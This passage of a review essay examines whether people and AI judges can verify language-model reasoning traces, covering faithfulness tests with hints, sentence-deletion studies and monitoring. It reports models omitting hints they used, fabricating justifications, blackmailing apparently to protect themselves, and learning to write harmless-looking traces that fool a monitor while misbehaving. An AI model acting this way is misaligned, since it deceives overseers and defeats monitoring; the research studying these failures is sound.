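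Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The algorithm's derivations did worse than the raw traces, summaries and explanations. People rated the texts in nearly the opposite order. With 25 raters for each kind of text, raw traces scored about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on how easy they were to follow and how complete they seemed, and the derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Raters also found the raw traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 out of 5 compared with 2.31 for the derivations.

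The paper gives the number of participants as both 100 and 125, and it calls the scores medians although figures such as 3.46 look like averages. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions needed only one or two facts, so the result may not hold for larger models or harder problems. Still, the result fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a model's solutions became harder to read when they trained it only to get right answers.

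Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and produce separate explanations for people to read. Their ratings suggest that people would find such explanations more pleasant to read, but not that they would catch more errors in them, because nobody in the study had to find any. Raters did score how far they agreed that a trace had no major gaps, but Park and colleagues found that most readers don't report a gap even when a researcher has created one by deleting a step.

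## Whether people can tell which steps shaped the answer

Someone who follows every line of a trace may still not know which lines influenced the model's output. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 university graduates which earlier sentence in a trace had affected the wording of a later one. Their average score was barely better than guessing, and Levy and colleagues conclude that people read a false story into the text. But the study did not ask which sentence led to the answer.

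### Deleting one sentence at a time

The traces came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 primary-school maths problems that both solved every time. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, cut the trace off just before the later one, and had the model write the next sentence again. They switched off the model's randomness, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, they called the deleted sentence causal.

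In symbols, q is the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences of the trace, and M(…) is the next sentence that the model writes after the text in brackets. A candidate sentence s_c influences a target sentence s_t, written s_c → s_t, under this condition:

s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c), for c < t − 1

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The restriction c < t − 1 excludes the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses the last sentence of its text writes it again. An AI judge rated the old and new sentences for similarity on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and they agreed with the judge on all 200 pairs they checked by hand.

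A step's influence, by this definition, can differ from its logical role. If someone deletes "the perimeter is the sum of the three sides" from the triangle trace, a capable model will probably still write 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 after the Pythagoras line. In that case, the deleted sentence had no influence on the last one, even though the argument relies on it.

### Eighty graduates, fifty questions

Each question showed a problem and a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of the sentence the model wrote after that deletion. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, which took about an hour, and high scorers earned up to £5 extra.

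Participants scored 29.3% on average (29.0% in a figure caption), compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science or engineering background scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Neither a higher degree nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a significant difference. Participants spent 52 seconds on a typical question, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

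Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right choice. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of them (40%). The abstract still gives 42% in its latest version, from 28 August 2025, but no whole number of right answers out of 25 comes to 42%.

Levy and colleagues call this consensus a shared illusion, which is a little harsh. The most popular choice was right on 20 of the 50 questions, and guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time. Readers as a group did pick up something about what influenced the model, though their most popular choice was wrong on most questions.

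Scores also depended heavily on the model. People got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. The difference is highly significant in the paper's tests, but those tests account for variation between people and not between questions. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a new set could give a rather different gap, and a rather different overall score from the 29.3% reported.

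### The sprint example

One of the paper's examples is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How far does he run in total? The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options, in the order they appear in the trace, are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
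- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct choice is C. Without sentence C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. B looks more obvious because it states that the target repeats.

B fails because the 60 metres is also in the problem, which the model can see throughout. No deletion in this experiment could remove a fact given in the problem. Deleting C did change what the model wrote next, but the model would still need the 60 metres at some point, and it presumably reaches 540 metres either way. The experiment can't confirm that, because Levy and colleagues didn't let the model continue.

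The paper also prints four questions that most participants got wrong:

| Target sentence | Most popular choice | Sentence whose deletion changed the target | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about whether a restarted download loses its progress | The fact that the download restarts | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step", then a first step |
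| "Wait, is that right?" | The price of a discounted glass, $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
| A calculation of Charleston's sheep as 4 times Seattle's 20 | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A plan to find Charleston's number first |
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | Repairs raised the house's value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value..." |

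In the download question, the model replaced the missing sentence with a near copy. It may then have written the same question about lost progress as before, only one sentence later. The experiment would still count that as a change of meaning, because it compares only the next sentence.

In the glasses question, the trace begins with "Okay, let's see", and deleting that line stopped the model from expressing doubt, 17 sentences later, about its total. Hardly anyone would guess that the two were connected. On a harder problem, whether the model checks its work could matter a lot, but here it had already worked out the total of $64.

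In the other two questions, the influential sentence states a fact, so readers' difficulty isn't limited to filler. The popular choice in the sheep question is wrong because the trace repeats the "four times" just before the target. But the trace also states twice that Seattle has 20 sheep, so readers couldn't have worked out the answer by checking which facts a deletion would remove.

### Wording or solution?

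One objection, suggested by the sprint example, is that readers may have a fair idea of which steps the solution depended on and fail only at predicting what the model will say next. Levy and colleagues did not measure how deleting a step affected the final answer.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, did measure this, using the same maths problems and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They deleted single steps from traces that had reached the right answer and asked the model to answer from what was left. For R1 on these problems, no deletion made the answer wrong. Across four models and two sets of problems, deleting a step made the answer wrong for at most 8.9% of steps. These figures are low partly because a later step often repeats the deleted result. Still, the sentences that Levy and colleagues count as causal probably had little effect on whether R1 answered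 correctly.

Turning off the randomness can also make a tiny influence look decisive and hide a large one. Suppose, roughly speaking, that the model is 51% likely to continue with the 60 metres and 49% likely to make a plan. A deletion that reverses those odds changes the output, so the deleted sentence counts as causal. Another deletion could cut the likelihood of the original continuation from 95% to 55%, but the output would stay the same, so that deleted sentence would count as having no influence.

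However, the instructions don't explain participants' mistakes. They told participants to find the sentence whose absence would make the AI write something different, and the hint showed how the new sentence began. In the download question, the hint nearly reveals the answer by repeating the idea of breaking the problem down, yet most people chose the sentence about the restart. They seem to have looked for the sentence that made the target sentence reasonable, as people normally would when reading an argument.

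Calling option C filler may also be inaccurate. A later paper, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), compares a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, and who can only read a whiteboard and add one word to it. That person might rely on a phrase like "let me break this down" as a cue for what to do next, even if an onlooker saw nothing useful in it.

Some evidence suggests that sentences of this general kind matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 long traces on maths problems that a model solved only some of the time. They had the model continue 100 times from each point in a trace, then compared its final answers when it wrote the original sentence with its answers when it wrote something different. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than calculations did. But when they stopped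 the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations had the most effect. Whether a reader is right to pick a calculation as the important step therefore depends on which measure is used.

The plans in those traces may also have had more content than "let me break this down step by step", which only announces a plan. When a model always gets the problem right, as it did in the study by Levy and colleagues, even a real plan can do little to change the answer.

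Levy and colleagues showed that people are bad at predicting how deleting one sentence changes the next. This undermines the common assumption that when two sentences in a trace are related, the first prompted the second. It doesn't show that people misjudge which steps mattered to the solution. The paper also makes the broader claim that models use language by vastly different rules from people, but the study lacks the comparison needed to support it. The researchers didn't ask participants which deleted line in a person's written reasoning would have changed that person's next sentence, and participants might have done badly at that too.

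### Motives that don't matter

A trace from a less ordinary task better supports the worry about false stories. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Some traces contain lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

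To test such a line, the researchers had the model rewrite the trace from that point, and repeated this until the idea stopped coming back. This deals with the problem in the download question, where the model restored what the researchers had deleted. Removing the self-preservation lines had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more. Macar and colleagues didn't ask people which lines seemed important, so it is a guess, though a natural one, that readers would misjudge them.

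They also compared ways of altering a trace. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from another trace, usually had little effect on the model's decision. The effect was much larger when the inserted sentence had the intended meaning and the model itself had generated it at that point in the trace. Inserting text that the model would be unlikely to write can therefore understate how much a step matters. Cutting a sentence from the middle of a trace may have the same problem, since the model might never have written the text that results.

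### Measuring the effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid editing the trace at all. They stop a model before a step, let it finish 50 times, and count how often it arrives at the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's importance, which they call its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

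Here, s is everything before the step, and a is the step itself. V is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is that chance after the model has written a. In one trace about a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A and finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%. The second step has an advantage of 0.42, although the two steps read much alike.

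With 50 tries, luck alone can produce sizeable differences between neighbouring steps, so Du and colleagues pooled the results over stretches of the trace where the chance stayed level. They counted a step as important only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and could locate the change at that one step. In the main test, which used responses from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with extended thinking off, fewer than 2% of steps qualified.

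Four language models, not people, judged these traces, and one of them was the same small model that had written the responses. The models saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the step in question. Du and colleagues first asked them to rate each step without any training for the task. Random ratings would score about 0.02, and even a perfect reader would score only about 0.6 because the labels contain noise. The best model scored 0.065. Training the same four models on thousands of labelled steps helped a good deal, but mainly when the response had ended in a wrong answer.

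| Response | Trained readers' score | Score of a near-perfect reader | Important steps among the 0.5% rated highest | Same, near-perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–29% | 56–72% |

The trained readers' most confident picks were about as good as the noise allows when the response was wrong, but when it was right, most of the steps they picked had made no real difference.

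Du and colleagues suggest two reasons. The turning point in a wrong response is often where the model states its final answer, which is easy to find without understanding the reasoning. A mistake may also be easier to see than the step that put a solution on the right track. In roughly half of the wrong responses from models with thinking mode off, a single step accounted for most of the model's shift toward its wrong answer. The readers were also shown the correct answer, which probably made mistakes easier to notice.

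Another result from the paper helps explain the gap. When Du and colleagues measured importance by the chance of reaching the *correct* answer, rather than the response's own answer, the trained readers no longer did better, relative to chance, on wrong responses than on right ones. The two measures are the same for a right response, so the change must come mostly from the wrong responses. It seems that readers could see where the model committed to a wrong answer, but had much more trouble seeing where it lost its chance of the right one.

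Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar result by deleting sentences. They kept only problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning, and looked for the smallest set of sentences that still led to the right answer. A strong AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the text to classify each sentence as removable or not. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers that used the original model's internal activity were right at least 80% of the time. The researchers had used internal signals to help label the sentences, which could favour those classifiers, so they repeated the test with other labels.

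### How far this answers the objection

Du and colleagues address the main part of the objection to the sentence-deletion test by measuring the effect on the final answer. A step that only changes the next sentence's wording gets an advantage of zero. They also use many continuations instead of one, so a near tie can't be mistaken for a large effect.

But advantage isn't quite what people mean when they say a step was important to the solution. Once the triangle trace says that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, a good model will find the third side and get 30 almost every time. The Pythagoras line then has an advantage near zero because the model would have written it anyway, even though nobody could add up the sides without it. Du and colleagues accept this and regard zero as the right result for a step that adds nothing new to the prediction. A reader could therefore sensibly pick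 the Pythagoras line as important and fail their test.

The results also provide little direct evidence about people. If models trained on thousands of labelled examples can't find the important steps in a correct response, a person without that training seems unlikely to do much better, but nobody has tested this. Most of the tests used small models with thinking mode off. With it on, trained readers beat chance but fell even further short of a near-perfect reader. All these methods measure only influence among the written steps, so they miss anything that affected the model without appearing in the trace.

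On easy problems, there may be no important step for a reader to find. Du and colleagues report that often no step was important when their small model correctly answered problems from the set Levy and colleagues used. When Zhai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 only the opening chunk of its own trace on such problems, it answered correctly in at least half of the cases. Readers who have to choose one of four sentences can't say that none affected the answer, even when that is true.

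## What the text leaves out however carefully it is read

The graduates who misjudged which sentences had shaped a trace could at least read those sentences. Sometimes what decided the answer isn't in the trace, and readers can't detect it from the text, however skilled they are or however long they spend. One example is the triangle trace, which was written around a remembered 30 cm.

Researchers can uncover such omissions by running the model more than once and changing what it sees. In a 2023 study that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, with the options arranged so that the right answer to every example had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and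 they gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers it led them to choose.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the experiment rules out the simple account in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. But the evidence comes from comparing many cases, and someone reading a single explanation has nothing to compare it with.

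### The hint experiment

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on other models, in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, count the hint as used. Set aside every other case.
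4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag labelled as the answer key, and a note about which letter the grading software expected. Only the hint differs between the two runs, so a switch to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint caused it, though in any single case the model could have changed its answer for another reason.

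In the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. According to Young, models in the same experiment that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could examine a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

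If a hint is wrong, a reader who can solve the problem may find an error in the trace, but not what caused it. If the hint is correct, there may be no error to find. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### The same test on newer models

Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights, some released in early 2026, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

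R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which R1 scored 59%. These percentages depend on the test as well as the model.

Young's two ways of scoring the same traces show how much the judging matters:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
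|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in a tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method accepted any trace with a matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three AI judges. So nearly all the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. Someone reading the other half would see the opinion but have to guess that it had determined the answer.

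The published rates rank the models differently under the two methods, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 by Sonnet's judgment and first by the other method.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing information, although a short answer may just leave out most of a long trace.

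The experiment is hard to run on models that ignore the hints, because researchers get few cases to score, and those few may be unusual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time. Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4.

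### Ordinary questions asked both ways round

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences in plain questions. They asked models whether X was larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped, so the correct answers had to be yes to one and no to the other.

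Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both questions in one such pair. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked the reverse, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In the paper's printed example, it argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model was already inclined to answer no before it reasoned.

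Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gave the wrong answer.

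| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models are all old now. The lowest rate, two pairs out of 4,834, is also partly due to the model declining to answer. That version of Claude had a small thinking budget, and on 27% of the questions it declined to give a yes or no at least once. With a much larger budget, it declined less often and made up reasons more often, and its rate rose slightly.

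The flagged pairs don't all prove that a model made up its reasons afterwards. A change of wording might make the model recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and then reason honestly from them. In a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model was choosing facts to suit an answer, partly because they could detect some of the bias in its internal activity before the reasoning began. The clearest cases of made-up reasons are the 18% or so in which only the argument changed.

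### Why these rates are so much lower

R1 failed to acknowledge 61% of the hints it used in Anthropic's test and 25% in Young's, yet Arcuschin and colleagues flagged only 0.37% of its pairs. Part of the gap comes from what each percentage is a percentage of. The hint studies count only the answers that a hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair. Young's results can be put on a similar footing:

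share of all runs with a hidden influence = share of answers changed × share of those unacknowledged

Across the 12 models, the five text hints changed 34.4% of answers. Of those changes, 30.3% went unacknowledged, or about 10% of all runs with such a hint. The figure for R1 is also about 10%, well below 25% but far above 0.37%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions and the threshold. Every prompt in a hint study contains a strong influence that the reasoning can leave out, while an ordinary question may contain nothing comparable. The 50-point threshold also excludes weaker biases. If a bias towards "no" makes three in ten responses wrong on one question and none on the other, the difference is only 30 points and the pair isn't counted.

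More importantly, the paired test detects only influences that produce contradictory answers. If a model remembers which of two films came out first and then writes a derivation it didn't need, it will answer both questions correctly and won't be counted. The 0.04% therefore doesn't estimate how often Claude's traces leave out something important.

The low rates could also overstate what they do count. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than enough to account for every pair flagged for R1. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

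### Right answers with invalid working

A trace can also reach a right answer that its steps don't support. Arcuschin and colleagues found this in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which an equation has solutions. It tried a single example with n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination.

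A careful reader could catch that leap. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often right answers come with invalid working. They used computer-generated maths problems in which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. In the running example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in a marsh.

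The team trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. Nothing in its training rewarded concealment. They then gave it longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers, of 4,096 | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

Of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems, 366 had faults visible in the trace itself, mostly text too garbled for the program to read. The other 384 were well formed and arithmetically correct but didn't fit the problem, nearly all because a step used the wrong quantity. Readers could find these 384 by comparing each step with the problem, but not by checking the arithmetic alone.

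Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured validity, not faithfulness. In the manatee problem, there are 21 manatees in a marsh and 21 salivary glands in a manatee, so a model that adds the wrong 21 still gets the right total. Its trace is invalid but may be an exact record of what the model did. Some right answers may also be luck, because the problems use arithmetic in which every result is a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

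The team also trained a model on traces after scrambling roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each one. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems. A model trained to answer without any trace solved 25%, so the invalid traces evidently helped the model even though no reader could follow them.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks, because most of the problems evidently didn't need a trace. The model trained without traces solved 88% of the problems within the training range. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems solved 82%, which the team takes as a sign that a trace can serve no function, but the mismatched traces had little chance to affect the result.

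These are small models working on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. More generally, a trace may stay reliable on familiar problems but become less reliable on harder ones, where people most need to check it.

### Is an unmentioned hint unfaithful?

In the hint experiments, a trace counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; published at ACL 2026), object that a trace is a compressed account and can't include everything that affected the model. A hint might shape the steps that produce the answer without being named in the trace. They would call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful.

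When a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint, which matches the usual result. But some of those same traces passed other tests of faithfulness. One test replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the trace, and the trace passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test makes the model unlearn a single step and checks whether its answer changes. At least half of the traces that could be tested from one model passed.

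Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with a hint. Let c be the trace written without the hint, and c_h the one written with it. If p(…) is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over the questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how much more likely the hinted answer becomes when the model sees the question without the hint, along with the trace it wrote when the hint was present. An increase must come from the trace carrying some of the hint's influence. The professor hint produced an increase on every task in all three small models, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. When the hint was an answer in a tag, more of the influence usually bypassed the trace.

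This shows that the written steps often influence the model's answer, but it doesn't rule out rationalisation. A model could favour the hinted answer from the start, write an argument for it, and then become more likely to give that answer because the argument is in its text. The argument would have a real effect but still misrepresent why the model wrote it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% within 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They read the steady rise as a sign that the single traces had been incomplete and not unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts whatever the reason for the silence. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce a mention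 89% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone reading one trace would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. The AI judge that looked for mentions was right only 36% of the time when it reported one, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests using only traces without any of the hint's wording, and their conclusions held.

Much of this dispute is about the word "faithful". For Barez and colleagues, a faithful trace must include every factor that was critical to the answer, so a trace that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava count a trace as faithful if its steps contributed to the answer. If a hint influences the steps but the trace never mentions it, the trace can be unfaithful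 by the first standard and faithful by the second. Under either standard, a reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer will be misled.

### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

People may be able to catch bad behaviour without a complete record of the model's reasoning. METR suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad, which should reveal the most when a model can't do the task without it. In a typical hint experiment, the model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. Planning sabotage would probably require some reasoning in the trace.

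To test this, METR gave models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles that took several steps. METR used special prompts to get the models to rely on the clues.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the trace plausibly omitted both the main steps of working out the clue and any mention of using it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. That trace meets METR's standard because it shows the calculation,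 even though its account of where the numbers came from is false. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, even with complex clues.

METR also gave the problems and traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. o3 did about as well when the clue was so simple that the original model didn't need to write about it. A trace that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without deriving it may look suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

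That result shows that the evidence was in the text, but not that people would find it. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the runs with clues used problems the model had failed ten times out of ten, while the runs without clues used problems it had solved at least once. The detector could have used the difficulty of the problem as well as the reasoning.

METR's results and the hint experiments are compatible. The hint experiments show that a trace can leave out a simple influence that decided the answer, while METR's results show that when a model has to write out its working to use a clue, that working nearly always appears in the trace. Neither result means that a clean trace proves the process was sound. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that a trace is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

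Even that use depends on how developers train the model. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues that rewarded models partly on a monitor's assessment of their traces. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept misbehaving.

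## Whether AI judges can stand in for human raters

Many researchers now use an AI judge, a language model that rates traces or answers in place of a person, because people are slow and expensive. METR, for example, had another model read traces to determine whether they revealed the use of a clue. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students each took about 27 minutes to judge 17 answers. The same study compared seven AI models on 1,000 questions each, using three AI judges to assess every answer with and without its reasoning. At the students' pace, those 42,000 verdicts would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

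An AI judge is a good stand-in for human raters if it gives the verdicts they would give, including the wrong ones. A judge that catches every error is a good checker, but researchers can't use it to estimate how many errors readers miss.

### Balanced verifiability

Zhu and colleagues wanted to score how well a model's reasoning helps a reader tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this because a rater can score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

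Their score, balanced verifiability, starts with a rater judging each answer without the reasoning. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The rater then judges each answer with the reasoning, and the score is the average of the four groups' accuracy:

v = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) / 4

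Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 80 of them right:

| Answer | Verdict without the reasoning | Number | Judged correctly with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 (25%) |

The rater judged 81 of the 100 answers correctly, but balanced verifiability is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.65. The measure weights each group equally, so the eight wrong answers that had already fooled the rater count as much in total as the 70 easy right ones. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and so does one who ignores the reasoning and repeats their earlier verdicts.

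### Nineteen students and forty problems

To compare their AI judges with people, Zhu and colleagues chose 40 competition-maths problems with AI-written solutions, half of them wrong. The human raters were students who had all passed a screening test in judging such solutions. Each student judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight with it, and had at most four minutes per answer and no calculator or scratch paper. The AI judges were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small models. They answered yes or no, either immediately or after writing up to 256 tokens of their own reasoning.

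| Rater | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Agreement with students (κ), answer only | Agreement with students (κ), with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% | – | – |
| AI judges, answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| AI judges, thinking first | 85.0% | 90.8% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The last two columns give Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

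κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept 90% of answers at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In one study described in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), an AI judge and human experts agreed 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59.

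Zhu and colleagues call the agreement between their AI judges and students high. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of AI judges for document search, gives the usual convention, which classes a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

A kappa of 0.5 is also less informative here than it looks. The judges and the students were both right most of the time, so they would often have agreed even if their mistakes had nothing to do with each other. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and mistakes equally common on both, unrelated mistakes would give

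κ ≈ (2 × 0.848 − 1) × (2 × 0.809 − 1) ≈ 0.43

The observed figure was 0.50. For judges that thought first, the figures would be about 0.47 without the reasoning and 0.50 with it if their mistakes were unrelated to the students' mistakes. The observed figures were 0.48 and 0.49. So the judges' mistakes are of very little use for predicting which answers fooled the students, which is what a stand-in most needs to get right.

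People may not predict one another's mistakes any better. By the same formula, two students with unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.38. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the students agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 0.5 is poor or as good as could be expected.

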